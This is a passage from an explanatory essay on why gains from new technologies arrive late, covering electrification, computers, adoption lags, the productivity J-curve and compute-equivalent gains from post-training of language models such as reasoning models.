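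French cotton spinning is the closest match to factory electrification. In both cases, much of the new knowledge was built into factories, so owners of old buildings struggled to use it and newcomers gained most. The French evidence is also better in one respect, because the main types of spinning machine did not change until the self-acting mule spread in the 1840s. But mechanics kept making smaller improvements to the existing machines, so not all of the 82 percent came from better organization.

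### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviewed the usual explanations. One was that computers were not really everywhere, since they made up a small share of the capital stock and could add only so much to growth. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computers rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 percent of American equipment investment in 1996, adjusted for prices, while productivity growth remained flat. Computers could be a large share of new equipment but a small share of the capital stock because firms also had decades' worth of buildings and older machines.

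American productivity growth then sped up in about 1995 and stayed high until about 2004. This looked to many economists like the delayed gain that Paul David had predicted from the history of electricity. The table breaks down the first part of the revival, using estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts reproduces. The figures are percentage points a year for American businesses outside farming.

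| Source of growth | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing and communications capital per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Greater efficiency in producing that capital | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More capital of other kinds | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Greater efficiency in the rest of the economy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **1.36** | **1.54** | **2.43** |

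Labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between the last two periods. The top two rows rose by 0.92, enough to account for all of it. Efficiency growth in the rest of the economy slowed slightly, when it should have risen if firms had finally learned to reorganize around computers they already owned. On these figures, the revival came from an investment boom in equipment that was improving very quickly. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2008), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, found that early studies had considered information technology fairly unimportant, and that economists changed their minds only after this boom.

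Some evidence still supports a delayed gain. Efficiency in the rest of the economy had grown almost twice as fast in 1991–1995 as before. After 2000 the contributions from making and using information technology both fell, but productivity kept growing quickly, which suggests that something else had begun to help. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt proposed that part of the 1990s surge came from organizational changes firms had made over previous decades. Growth accounting can misdate such gains because it leaves out much of the spending on reorganization and software. Juhász and colleagues also cite research in which the gap between the best and worst firms widened in industries that adopted information technology, as it had in cotton spinning.

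In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubted that there had been much of a paradox. Computing and communications technology was already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1974–1990, nearly twice what steam added at its peak. Part of the difference arises because modern price indexes count better computers as more computers, but Crafts's rough correction for this would still leave computers ahead. He suggested that the real puzzle was why economists had expected a larger effect so soon.

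Like steam, computers are a poor example of a core technology that stayed the same until its complement arrived. The first commercial computers went on sale in 1951, 44 years before the revival began. But by 1995 firms got far more computing power for their money, and much of the revival came directly from that improvement. Reorganization may well have contributed, but its share cannot be worked out from the national figures.

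### How long technologies take to reach different countries

A few well-known cases cannot show what is typical. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in up to 166 countries. They defined the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Records of first use are rare, so they inferred the adoption date from how the technology's use grew afterwards.

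Their method relies on the fact that the use of a new technology usually grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, their equation has the form

log(use) = a + b × t + c × log(t − T)

where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. The constant a captures how heavily a country uses the technology, b is a steady trend, and c sets the strength of the early burst of growth. The last term adds c/(t − T) to the growth rate. Ten years after adoption this is a tenth of c, and fifty years after adoption it is only a fiftieth. If growth is still slowing sharply, adoption must have been recent. If the curve has settled into a nearly straight line, adoption happened long ago. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

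Comin and Hobijn dated the invention of steam and motor ships to an American patent of 1788. From the shape of each country's adoption curve, they estimated that the United States adopted the ships in 1813 (a lag of 25 years), Argentina in 1868 (80 years), Japan in 1901 (113 years) and Nigeria in 1959 (171 years).

The approach has weaknesses. Comin and Hobijn took b and c from American data and applied them to every country, and they assumed that a country's lag for a given technology stayed constant. They discarded nearly a third of their estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Wars, noisy data and records that started too late caused many of these implausible results. Among the estimates they kept, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average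 of 45 years.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a similar average lag of 41 years. The averages for individual technologies ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. Electricity took 49 years, cars 39, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. Solar power (56 years) and electric cars (37 years) had much longer lags than other recent technologies.

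Adoption lags seem to have shortened. Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, and that this trend began long before computers. But some of the apparent speed of the newest technologies is an artefact of the data. Comin and Hobijn's data ended in 2003, and they required more than ten annual observations, so a country that first went online in 2000 could not appear in the internet average. The same problem probably affects 4G, which dates from 2009. It matters much less for cars or electricity, which had more than a century to spread, so the shortening between steamships and cars is probably real.

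Adoption is also only the start of the process that delayed the gains from electricity. By this measure, a country adopts electricity when it first uses it, even if its factories need another thirty years to reorganize. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, though mobile networks are an exception.

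Fink and colleagues report that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million users a month by mid-2023, within a year of its release. That is very fast adoption, but here too, the number of users does not measure how soon they or their employers got most of the value.

### Technologies that were useful almost at once

Some inventions are useful almost immediately. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and announced them at the end of December. Within weeks, doctors were using them to examine broken bones and to find needles and bullets in patients' bodies. Physics laboratories already had the necessary vacuum tubes, high-voltage coils and photographic plates. Surgeons already knew how to set a bone or remove a bullet, and an X-ray showed them where to work. The first images were valuable even before better tubes and protection from radiation made X-rays more useful and much safer.

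The French paper mills are a less dramatic case. Their main new technology, the Fourdrinier machine, mechanized the forming of paper sheets. Owners usually rebuilt the part of the mill that housed the machine and left the rest alone. Stages of papermaking could even take place in separate buildings, so changing one did not disrupt the others. Workers needed training, but there is little record of serious trouble managing them. The surveys are too far apart to show how soon each mill benefited, but they show no sign of the long period of failed experiments that cotton spinners went through.

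French metalworks switched from charcoal to coal in much the same way, by modifying or replacing their furnaces. British ironmasters had begun smelting with coke, a fuel made from coal, early in the eighteenth century. The French adopted the method late, but the lag after adoption was short because they had little to reorganize. By contrast, cotton spinners and American factory owners faced much of their delay after they bought the new machines.

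In all of these quick cases, the new technology replaced or improved one step in an established process. Its users already had the equipment, skills and buildings for the other steps. Factories could also use electric motors this way, to turn their old shafts, and the gain was then small but immediate. The larger gain required changing many steps at once. A technology's lag may therefore depend as much on how people choose to use it as on the technology itself.

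### Which technologies enter the history

Writers on delayed gains often cite electricity, steam and computers, partly because their delays were so striking. X-rays are not a standard example in the economics of growth because there was no puzzling delay to explain. A reader who knows only the famous cases will probably overestimate how long an ordinary invention takes to become useful.

The historical evidence also leaves out failures. The definition Crafts uses requires a general purpose technology to eventually come into wide use, which excludes inventions whose complements never arrived. Fink and colleagues likewise limited their main sample to major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Suppose that 40 out of 100 inventions get the complement they need, after 40 years on average, and the other 60 never do. A history of only the successes would report the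 40-year lag but omit the 60 failures. Historical lags are therefore poor evidence of how likely a gain was, although they are evidence of how long it took when it came.

The electric car shows how easily a technology can move from one group to the other. Fink and colleagues date it from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but manufacturers were already selling battery-powered cars in the 1890s. The average lag would be more than a century if measured from then. In 1950, when the electric car still needed a better battery, a historian could reasonably have called it a failure.

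The table gives approximate lags for the main cases. They do not all measure the same thing, and several would change substantially with a different starting date.

| Case | Starting date | Main gain | Approximate lag | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electricity, United States | 1883, first probable factory motor | 1919–1929 | 36 years or more | Expensive power, old factories and the need for new layouts |
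| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1850–1870 | 80–100 years | Low-pressure engines were costly to run; better engines and railways came later |
| Cotton spinning, France | 1760s–1770s, British machines | Some by 1800; more in 1806–1840 | Up to three decades after mills began to spread | Trial and error in mill design and management |
| Computers, United States | 1951, first commercial sales | 1995–2004 | About 44 years | Small share of capital at first; rapid improvement; possibly reorganization |
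| 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention | Adoption only | 41 years on average | Varied more between technologies than between countries |
| Papermaking machines, France | Adoption by each mill | By 1840 | No sign of a long delay after adoption | The machine fitted into existing mills |
| Medical X-rays | November 1895 | Early 1896 | Weeks | Doctors and laboratories already had the necessary skills and equipment |

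## Growth accounting: the productivity J-curve

Economists explain slow gains from new technologies in two ways. Some argue that the gains come late because people have to build the complements first. Others argue that part of the gain comes early, as new skills and procedures inside firms, but that official statistics leave it out. The productivity J-curve is a formal version of the second argument, though it grew out of older models based on the first.

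### Why inventors and users wait for each other

Toolmakers had little reason to redesign their lathes for motors while most customers used belts, so most lathes still needed belts and customers had little reason to give them up. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this problem in general terms in 1995. A better core technology makes it more worthwhile for users to invent things that build on it, and their inventions enlarge the market for further improvements to the core technology.

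Suppose a motor maker can develop a better motor for 10, and a factory owner can redesign a plant for 10. Either step alone brings a gain of 6, both bring 30, and the two firms split any gain equally. A firm that acts alone spends 10 and receives 3, but if both act, each receives 15. Neither firm wants to go first unless it is confident the other will follow.

Confidence doesn't fully solve the problem, because each firm receives only half of what its work adds. If the redesign cost 14, it would still be worth doing once the better motor existed, because it would raise the joint gain from 6 to 30. But the owner would receive only 12 of that increase, so the plant would stay as it is. A factory that buys motors also helps to pay for better ones, which benefit every other factory, but it has no reason to consider that benefit because it receives nothing for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded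 that firms dealing with each other at arm's length would innovate too little and too late.

Detroit Edison's offer of free motors and design work looks like a practical answer to its customers' costs of changing over. The utility paid part of those costs because it stood to sell more electricity.

### Sowing and reaping

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, model this dependence on complements across a whole economy. Each new general purpose technology prompts firms to invest in complementary inputs, and it affects the economy only after enough of them exist. Growth therefore comes in cycles. In the first phase, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. In the second, faster growth begins and lasts until the next technology starts a new cycle.

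A simplified example shows why output can fall. An economy has 100 workers, and each produces one unit a year with the old technology. When a new technology arrives, ten of them leave production to design complements for it, and together they finish one a year. Each complement adds 0.2 units a year to what a worker can produce with the new technology. The new technology needs more than five complements to outperform the old one, so until then the other 90 workers keep their old machines and produce 90 units a year. In year seven the sixth complement is ready, firms switch, and output rises to 108. It then grows by 18 a year for as long as new complements keep coming. Output falls, stays flat for six years and then jumps, even though the designers work at a steady pace.

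Helpman and Trajtenberg suggested that electrification, and perhaps computerization, may fit this pattern. American factory productivity did grow slowly before 1919, but in the model, a slowdown becomes visible only when many people are working on complements. Motors were still rare in the 1890s, so work on new electric factories could hardly have held back all of manufacturing then. The explanation is more plausible for the 1910s.

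Industries also rarely switch at the same time. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) modeled industries adopting at different times, which produced a series of two-phase cycles. Once every industry had adopted the technology, they all began new research and development, and a "second wave" of sustained growth followed. Because the early slowdowns are staggered, they might be too shallow to see in national figures. The broad surge of the 1920s could have been such a second wave, though it also fits the changes in wages and investment that David and Wright emphasized.

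In the example, measured output falls to 90 only because nobody counts the complements as output. Ten people spent six years making something of lasting value, and including their work would show a much smaller fall or none.

### From the productivity residual to the J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how large this kind of omission could be. They start with growth accounting, the method Crafts applied to steam, which rests on an equation for output:

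Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is measured output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. F is a rule that gives the output of any combination of capital and labour. A is total factor productivity. The method assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that under competition each input is paid what an extra unit of it adds to output. An input's share of income then shows how much output rises when that input increases. If labour receives 70 percent of income, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.7 percent.

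Let g( ) stand for the yearly growth rate of whatever is in the brackets, and let s(K) and s(L) be the shares of measured output that go to capital and labour. Productivity growth is the residual, the growth in output that neither input explains:

g(A) = g(Y) − s(K) × g(K) − s(L) × g(L)

If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital receives 30 percent of income, then productivity growth is 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1 percent.

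A firm that adopts a new technology also trains its staff, rewrites its procedures and learns how to manage the new work. Accountants usually record the cost as an ordinary expense, so the result does not count as investment. But the firm's workers and machines did produce it, and it later helps to produce other things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore add it to both sides of the equation:

Y + p × I = T × G(K, L, U)

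I is the year's intangible investment, meaning new training, procedures and know-how. Its price relative to measured output is p, so its value is p × I. U is intangible capital, the stock of these built up in earlier years. G is the production rule with all three inputs, and T is true total factor productivity.

Two more shares complete the calculation. Let h be the hidden share, which is the value of intangible investment divided by total output, Y + p × I. Let u be the share of total output that intangible capital earns. Total output grows at a weighted average of the two rates, (1 − h) × g(Y) + h × g(I). Subtracting the contribution of each input, weighted by its share of total output, leaves true productivity growth:

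g(T) = (1 − h) × g(A) + h × g(I) − u × g(U)

The error in the official figure is the difference between measured and true growth:

g(A) − g(T) = u × g(U) − h × [g(I) − g(A)]

The h term is the output that statisticians miss. When intangible investment grows quickly, firms move more of their workers and machines into work whose output isn't counted, so measured productivity growth is too low. The u term is the input that statisticians miss. As intangible capital grows, it helps produce ordinary goods, and the extra goods appear in the residual as higher efficiency, so measured productivity growth is too high.

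When a technology is new, firms are rapidly increasing their intangible investment but have little intangible capital, so the missing output is usually the larger error. Later, investment levels off while the capital stock is large and still growing, so the missing input becomes the larger error. The net error therefore dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. This order arises because firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it, and the equations alone do not guarantee it.

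### A worked example

Suppose an economy's labour and machines never change and produce 100 units a year. Firms then reorganize around a new technology, devoting 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 units' worth of work to new layouts and training over five years. The intangible capital created each year comes into use the next year, never wears out, and adds output worth 20 percent of its cost every year. Statisticians count neither the reorganization nor the capital it creates.

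| Year | Intangible capital in use | Total output | Intangible investment | True productivity | Measured productivity | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | n/a |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 95 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 101 | 10 | 100 | 91 | −4.2% |
| 3 | 15 | 103 | 15 | 100 | 88 | −3.3% |
| 4 | 30 | 106 | 10 | 100 | 96 | +9.1% |
| 5 | 40 | 108 | 5 | 100 | 103 | +7.3% |
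| 6 | 45 | 109 | 0 | 100 | 109 | +5.8% |
| 7 | 45 | 109 | 0 | 100 | 109 | 0.0% |

Measured productivity is total output minus the uncounted investment, because the inputs statisticians count never change. True productivity stays at 100 throughout. The economy produces more in year 7 than in year 0 because it has more capital, and every unit earns the same return. True productivity growth is zero every year, so the last column also shows the error in measured growth.

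Measured productivity rises by 21 units between years 3 and 6. Fifteen of these units come from the end of the reorganization, when people return to producing things that statisticians count. The other six come from the additional intangible capital. An economist who used the whole rebound to measure how much the new technology had improved production would considerably overestimate the improvement.

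The errors also tend to cancel over time. Measured output falls short of 100 by a total of 30 units in years 1 to 4. It exceeds 100 by 3 units in year 5 and by 9 in each year after that, so the surpluses make up the shortfall by the end of year 8. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar result over the very long run, after allowing for the return that investors require. If the new layouts wore out and nobody replaced them, measured productivity would eventually fall back to 100.

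### Estimates for the United States

Nobody records intangible investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. If a company owns $100 million of machinery and $10 million of computers, and investors value it at $200 million, they presumably think it owns something else worth $90 million. If companies with more computers regularly have larger gaps between market value and measured assets, each dollar of computers seems to go with about nine dollars of hidden assets. The ratio of market value to measured assets, which the paper calls the intangible multiplier, would then be 10 for computers.

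For research and development (R&D), the researchers estimated the ratio themselves from about 269,000 yearly observations of listed American companies between 1962 and 2017. Each dollar of a company's accumulated R&D was associated with between $1.51 and $2.84 of market value, depending on which other factors they included in the estimate. Each dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly $1 of market value, as expected if investors price ordinary assets at their cost.

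They had no comparable company data on software and computer hardware, so they assumed a ratio of 10 for both. They based this mainly on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer hardware and software.

They also had to simplify the formula. Economists usually calculate capital's share of income as whatever labour does not receive, which gives the wrong answer when some output and some capital are hidden. The researchers corrected for this and assumed that intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital. True productivity growth is then

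g(T) = (1 − h) × g(A) + h × [g(I) − g(K)]

Under this formula, official figures understate productivity growth only if the growth rate of intangible investment exceeds that of the capital stock by more than the rate of measured productivity growth. If intangible investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, official figures slightly overstate productivity growth. With a hidden share of 5 percent and measured growth of 1 percent, the overstatement is 0.05 percentage points a year.

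| Type of investment | Ratio of market value to measured assets | True productivity level compared with official level |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | Estimated for each year | 1.6% lower (end of 2017) |
| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | 3.2% higher (end of 2016) |
| Software | 10, assumed | 12.4% higher (start of 2017) |
| All three | As above | 15.9% higher (end of 2017) |

R&D causes little error in measured productivity growth because companies have invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades. Software causes the most because spending on it has usually grown much faster than other investment. The paper estimates that by the end of the 1990s, software alone was causing official figures to understate productivity growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year. Hardware had reached the later part of its J-curve, and slower investment in it had caused official figures to overstate growth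 at times since the dot-com crash.

The estimates imply that American firms have built trillions of dollars of uncounted assets, but do not explain the slowdown in measured productivity growth after 2004, which many economists wanted to understand.

| Total factor productivity growth per year | Official | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% |
| Slowdown, in percentage points | 1.23 | 1.49 |

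Growth was higher than the official figures in both periods, but the correction is larger for the earlier one, so the corrected slowdown is larger than the official one. If measured productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, the American economy would have been about $3.5 trillion larger by the end of 2017. On these estimates, hidden investment explains none of that gap. This result assumes that each dollar of software always comes with the same amount of hidden investment. If that amount had risen over time, more of the unmeasured output would fall in the later years.

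Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI was already lowering the official figures. American economic growth averaged 2.72 percent a year in 2000–2007 and 2.17 percent in 2010–2017, a difference worth $107 billion in the 2017 economy. Companies had invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016, so hidden investment of 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount would have filled the 2017 gap. They thought such a ratio was plausible because the ratios for computers were higher. But AI investment had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so they doubted that it could explain much of the slowdown in those years. They concluded that the effect was small but growing. They last revised the paper in January 2020, a few months before OpenAI described GPT-3.

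Even the calculation for 2017 overstates how much AI could lower measured growth. Hidden investment that stays at $107 billion a year reduces the level of measured output, but it reduces growth only in the first year. To keep growth 0.55 percentage points lower, hidden investment would have to rise by roughly another $107 billion every year.

### How reliable is the multiplier?

The 15.9 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed ratio of 10 for software and hardware. The 2002 estimate behind it, about $12, has a standard error of $4, so the true figure could plausibly be between $4 and $20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with ratios of 5, 3 and 2. A ratio of 10 means nine dollars of hidden assets for every measured dollar, while a ratio of 2 means only one. If the correction shrinks roughly in proportion to the hidden assets, the 12.4 percent for software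 falls to 5 or 6 percent with a ratio of 5, and to about 1.5 percent with a ratio of 2. Even at the lower ratios, they found that official figures understate productivity by an amount that grows over time.

The ratio also may not measure hidden investment at all. Well-managed companies may both buy more software and be worth more to investors, even if the software required no new training or procedures. The authors reply that they do not claim intangible assets cause high market values. They want only the average price that investors put on whatever goes with the measured assets.

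That reply is enough for valuing the assets companies hold at one moment, but not for correcting productivity. The correction applies the ratio to each year's new investment, and this is valid only if companies that buy more software also build proportionally more intangible capital. If good management was there all along, buying more software does not create the hidden output that the correction adds.

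For R&D, the researchers made a partial check by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences in management. The ratio fell from 2.73 to 2.16, and from 1.75 to 1.51 when they also accounted for spending on sales and administration. Permanent differences between companies therefore explain some but not all of the extra value. The paper has no equivalent check for software, where the assumed ratio is several times larger.

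Another difficulty is that the method assumes competitive markets and share prices that are correct on average. Investors also pay for a dominant company's ability to charge high prices, which raises its market value without being something the economy produced. They can also be too optimistic. The ratio for R&D varied substantially from year to year, and the real quantity of know-how per dollar seems unlikely to have changed that much.

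The method can also err in the other direction, because it cannot detect intangible investment that is unrelated to any measured asset, such as a reorganization by a company that buys no new equipment. The paper also acknowledges that ratios estimated for individual companies may not hold for a whole economy. The evidence that official figures missed some investment during the computer boom is fairly good, but 15.9 percent is best read as the result of one assumption about the size of that investment.

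### Late value and miscounted value

Paul David's history of electrification is mainly about value that arrived late, so even perfect measurement would have added little to the early productivity figures. The J-curve describes firms that were already producing valuable new procedures and skills while the official figures counted only the cost.

Official figures alone cannot distinguish a real fall in productivity from one that appears only because investment in knowledge goes uncounted. A second economy could have exactly the same measured productivity as the one in the worked example, even though its early work went into trial layouts that failed and taught nobody anything. Its output recovered later because managers copied a good design from abroad at no cost. In this economy, true productivity did fall to 88 and then rise to 109. French cotton spinning probably included both early mill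 owners who were learning to build a good mill and others who were wasting their money.

Share prices are limited evidence of whether a company has built valuable procedures, because investors will also pay more for one that has built nothing yet but has good prospects. Records of what firms spent on training and redesign would be better evidence.

For electrification, a rough calculation suggests that miscounting explains only a small part of the delay. Suppose true productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 2.75 percent a year from 1909 to 1929, instead of the measured 0.2 percent before 1919 and 5.3 percent after. Measured output would then have fallen behind true output by about 2.5 percent a year until 1919. By then, hidden investment would have had to make up more than a fifth of everything factories produced, and an even larger share after allowing for the intangible capital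 already in use. This is hard to believe because many factories had not yet adopted unit drive. If hidden investment had reached 5 percent of output by 1919, it would explain about half a percentage point of growth a year.

An owner who kept an old steam engine because it still worked, or because no power line had reached the town, was not making investments that the statistics missed. Miscounted investment matters only once firms begin to reorganize, so it may explain weak productivity figures during the change but not the years of waiting before it.

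Counting intangible investment does not make its benefits available sooner. A bridge enters the national accounts while workers are building it, but nobody can cross it until it opens. In year 3 of the worked example, people could buy only 88 units of ordinary goods, however valuable the unfinished reorganization was. The correction therefore leaves the lag unchanged, but it changes the estimated net gain because 45 units of earlier work must be counted against the later output.

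Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the more transformative a technology is, the more likely statisticians are to underestimate its early effects. Disappointing early figures are therefore easy to misread, because a technology that will never be very useful also produces them. As a partial test, they propose that a technology does not yet qualify as general purpose if investment in it brings no substantial intangible investment. This would exclude a machine that fits into an existing process, such as the French papermaking machine, but not a technology that firms reorganized around at great expense and for little return.

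## Model comparisons: what post-training adds to a pretrained model

AI researchers can measure the value of a complement by testing the same pretrained model with and without it. This is more direct than inferring the value of a reorganized factory from censuses and share prices, as economists have to do. The results are hard to compare across tests, though, because ten extra points on a maths test may represent much more or much less progress than ten on a test of general knowledge. Researchers therefore often convert score improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

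### How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI's 2023 survey of post-training enhancements, by Tom Davidson and three colleagues, sets out how to measure a complement's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50 percent on a test, and a complement raises its score to 60 percent. The researcher estimates C′, the training compute a model would need to score 60 percent without the complement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

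In one of the survey's examples, models called verifiers rate proposed solutions to maths problems so that a program can submit the best one. Developers had trained verifiers by checking only each solution's final answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people check every step instead, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points. Under the old method, the smaller model had scored 52 percent, and a model pretrained with 200 times as much compute had scored 72 percent.

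To convert the 8 points into compute, assume that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Since 200 is about 10 to the power of 2.3, each tenfold increase in compute adds b = 20 / 2.3 = 8.7 points. An improvement of 8 points therefore equals 8 / 8.7 = 0.92 tenfold increases, and 10 to the power of 0.92 is about 8. Checking every step improved the score roughly as much as using eight times the pretraining compute. The extra computation was about 0.001 percent of pretraining's, but people had to make 800,000 judgements, which at five seconds each would take more than 1,100 hours.

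The answer depends heavily on the slope of the line, which here is estimated from only two models. If 200 times more compute had added 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to about 69 times more compute. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the complement helps a lot, or that more pretraining helps very little on that test.

Often there are too few models to draw a line. In those cases, Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model with the complement that beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed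 no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

### Gains from the methods of 2020–2023

Davidson and colleagues group the methods they found into five types. Developers can give a model tools, improve the prompt, or add scaffolding, which is software that divides the work and passes information between copies of the model. They can also have the model produce many answers and choose among them, or prepare better data for further training. The table gives examples of each type.

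| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, share of original compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked solutions so that it reasons step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several paths to a solution | More than 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
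| Choosing answers | A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | More than 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Minerva, further trained on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on two maths and science tests, more than 67 on two harder ones | 10% | Same |
| Data | InstructGPT, the retrained GPT-3 | More than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on a few other tests, none on many | 0.3% | Same |

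The survey's estimates of the resources post-training requires are rough. Ouyang and colleagues put the extra training for the largest InstructGPT model at just under 2 percent of GPT-3's compute, several times the survey's estimate. The survey also leaves out human labour, as the verifier example shows.

The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT should be treated with particular caution. It is the product of a gain of 30 from imitating people's answers and a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several complements usually yields a much smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. The test also measured which answers people preferred, and InstructGPT had been trained to produce answers people prefer.

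Such improvements can contribute unevenly, as they did in AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. Its developers made six additions, one after another, to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. Two changes to the further training accounted for all of the net increase. The other four roughly cancelled out, though they might have mattered more in a different order.

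The survey's estimates are probably too high. Where a test allowed several comparisons, the researchers usually chose the one with the largest gain, and they drew on papers whose writers had reason to report tests that made a new method look good. Some of the larger models were also trained on too little data for their size, so they performed worse than they should have for the compute used.

To check how much this last problem mattered, Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting using newer models that had probably been trained on enough data. On seven tests the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 times, from more than 9 times in the original estimate. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless. The new tests involved less arithmetic and symbolic reasoning, so the results do not directly contradict the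 original estimate. But the typical gain of 5 to 20 times is better read as the gain a complement can produce on tests that suit it.

A gain measured on one model may also differ on a larger one. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Epoch AI's 2026 review of progress in AI software describes a similar effect in pretraining. In one set of small experiments, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older type to reach the same accuracy. When the researchers used 30 times more compute, the advantage grew to 26 times.

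Some complements have no compute-equivalent gain, because a pretrained model of any size would fail at the task without them. A model that can only produce text cannot synthesize a chemical, but GPT-4 did so after scientists connected it to laboratory equipment. This is a serious gap in the method, since the complements that most change how people can use a model are the hardest to express in compute.

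### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is the best-known example of a jump in performance that came mostly from post-training. In 2025 Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute its likely base, GPT-4o, would have needed to match o1. They plotted the test scores of OpenAI's other models against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, since scores must lie between 0 and 100 percent. They then read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's.

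On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the gain was about 9 times. Across this and two maths tests, early reasoning models gained roughly 10 times, with probably less than 20 percent more training compute. Ho and Berg made similar estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

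The method could underestimate or overestimate the gain from reasoning. The curve compares models from different years, and the later ones used better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1 had a better pretrained base than the researchers assumed, part of the measured gain came from the core technology.

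The improvement was broader than most of those in the 2023 survey. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no gain, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so provide a clear training signal. Most benchmark questions also have checkable answers, so reasoning probably helps less with ordinary work than with benchmarks.

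Reasoning models improve partly because of their training and partly because they write much more before answering. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "extended thinking" switched on and off to separate the two effects, and found a roughly even split. These gains multiply, so an evenly split tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from training and 3.2 times from longer thinking.

But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. So some of the half of the gain that Ho and Berg credit to training also came from longer answers. Turning on extended thinking multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

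### Who pays for longer thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this length adds a recurring cost. In his view, reinforcement learning improves models mostly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, so users pay for the gain again with each question. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but each question needs its own computation. A factory owner who rearranged the machines paid no comparable charge on each item the factory made.

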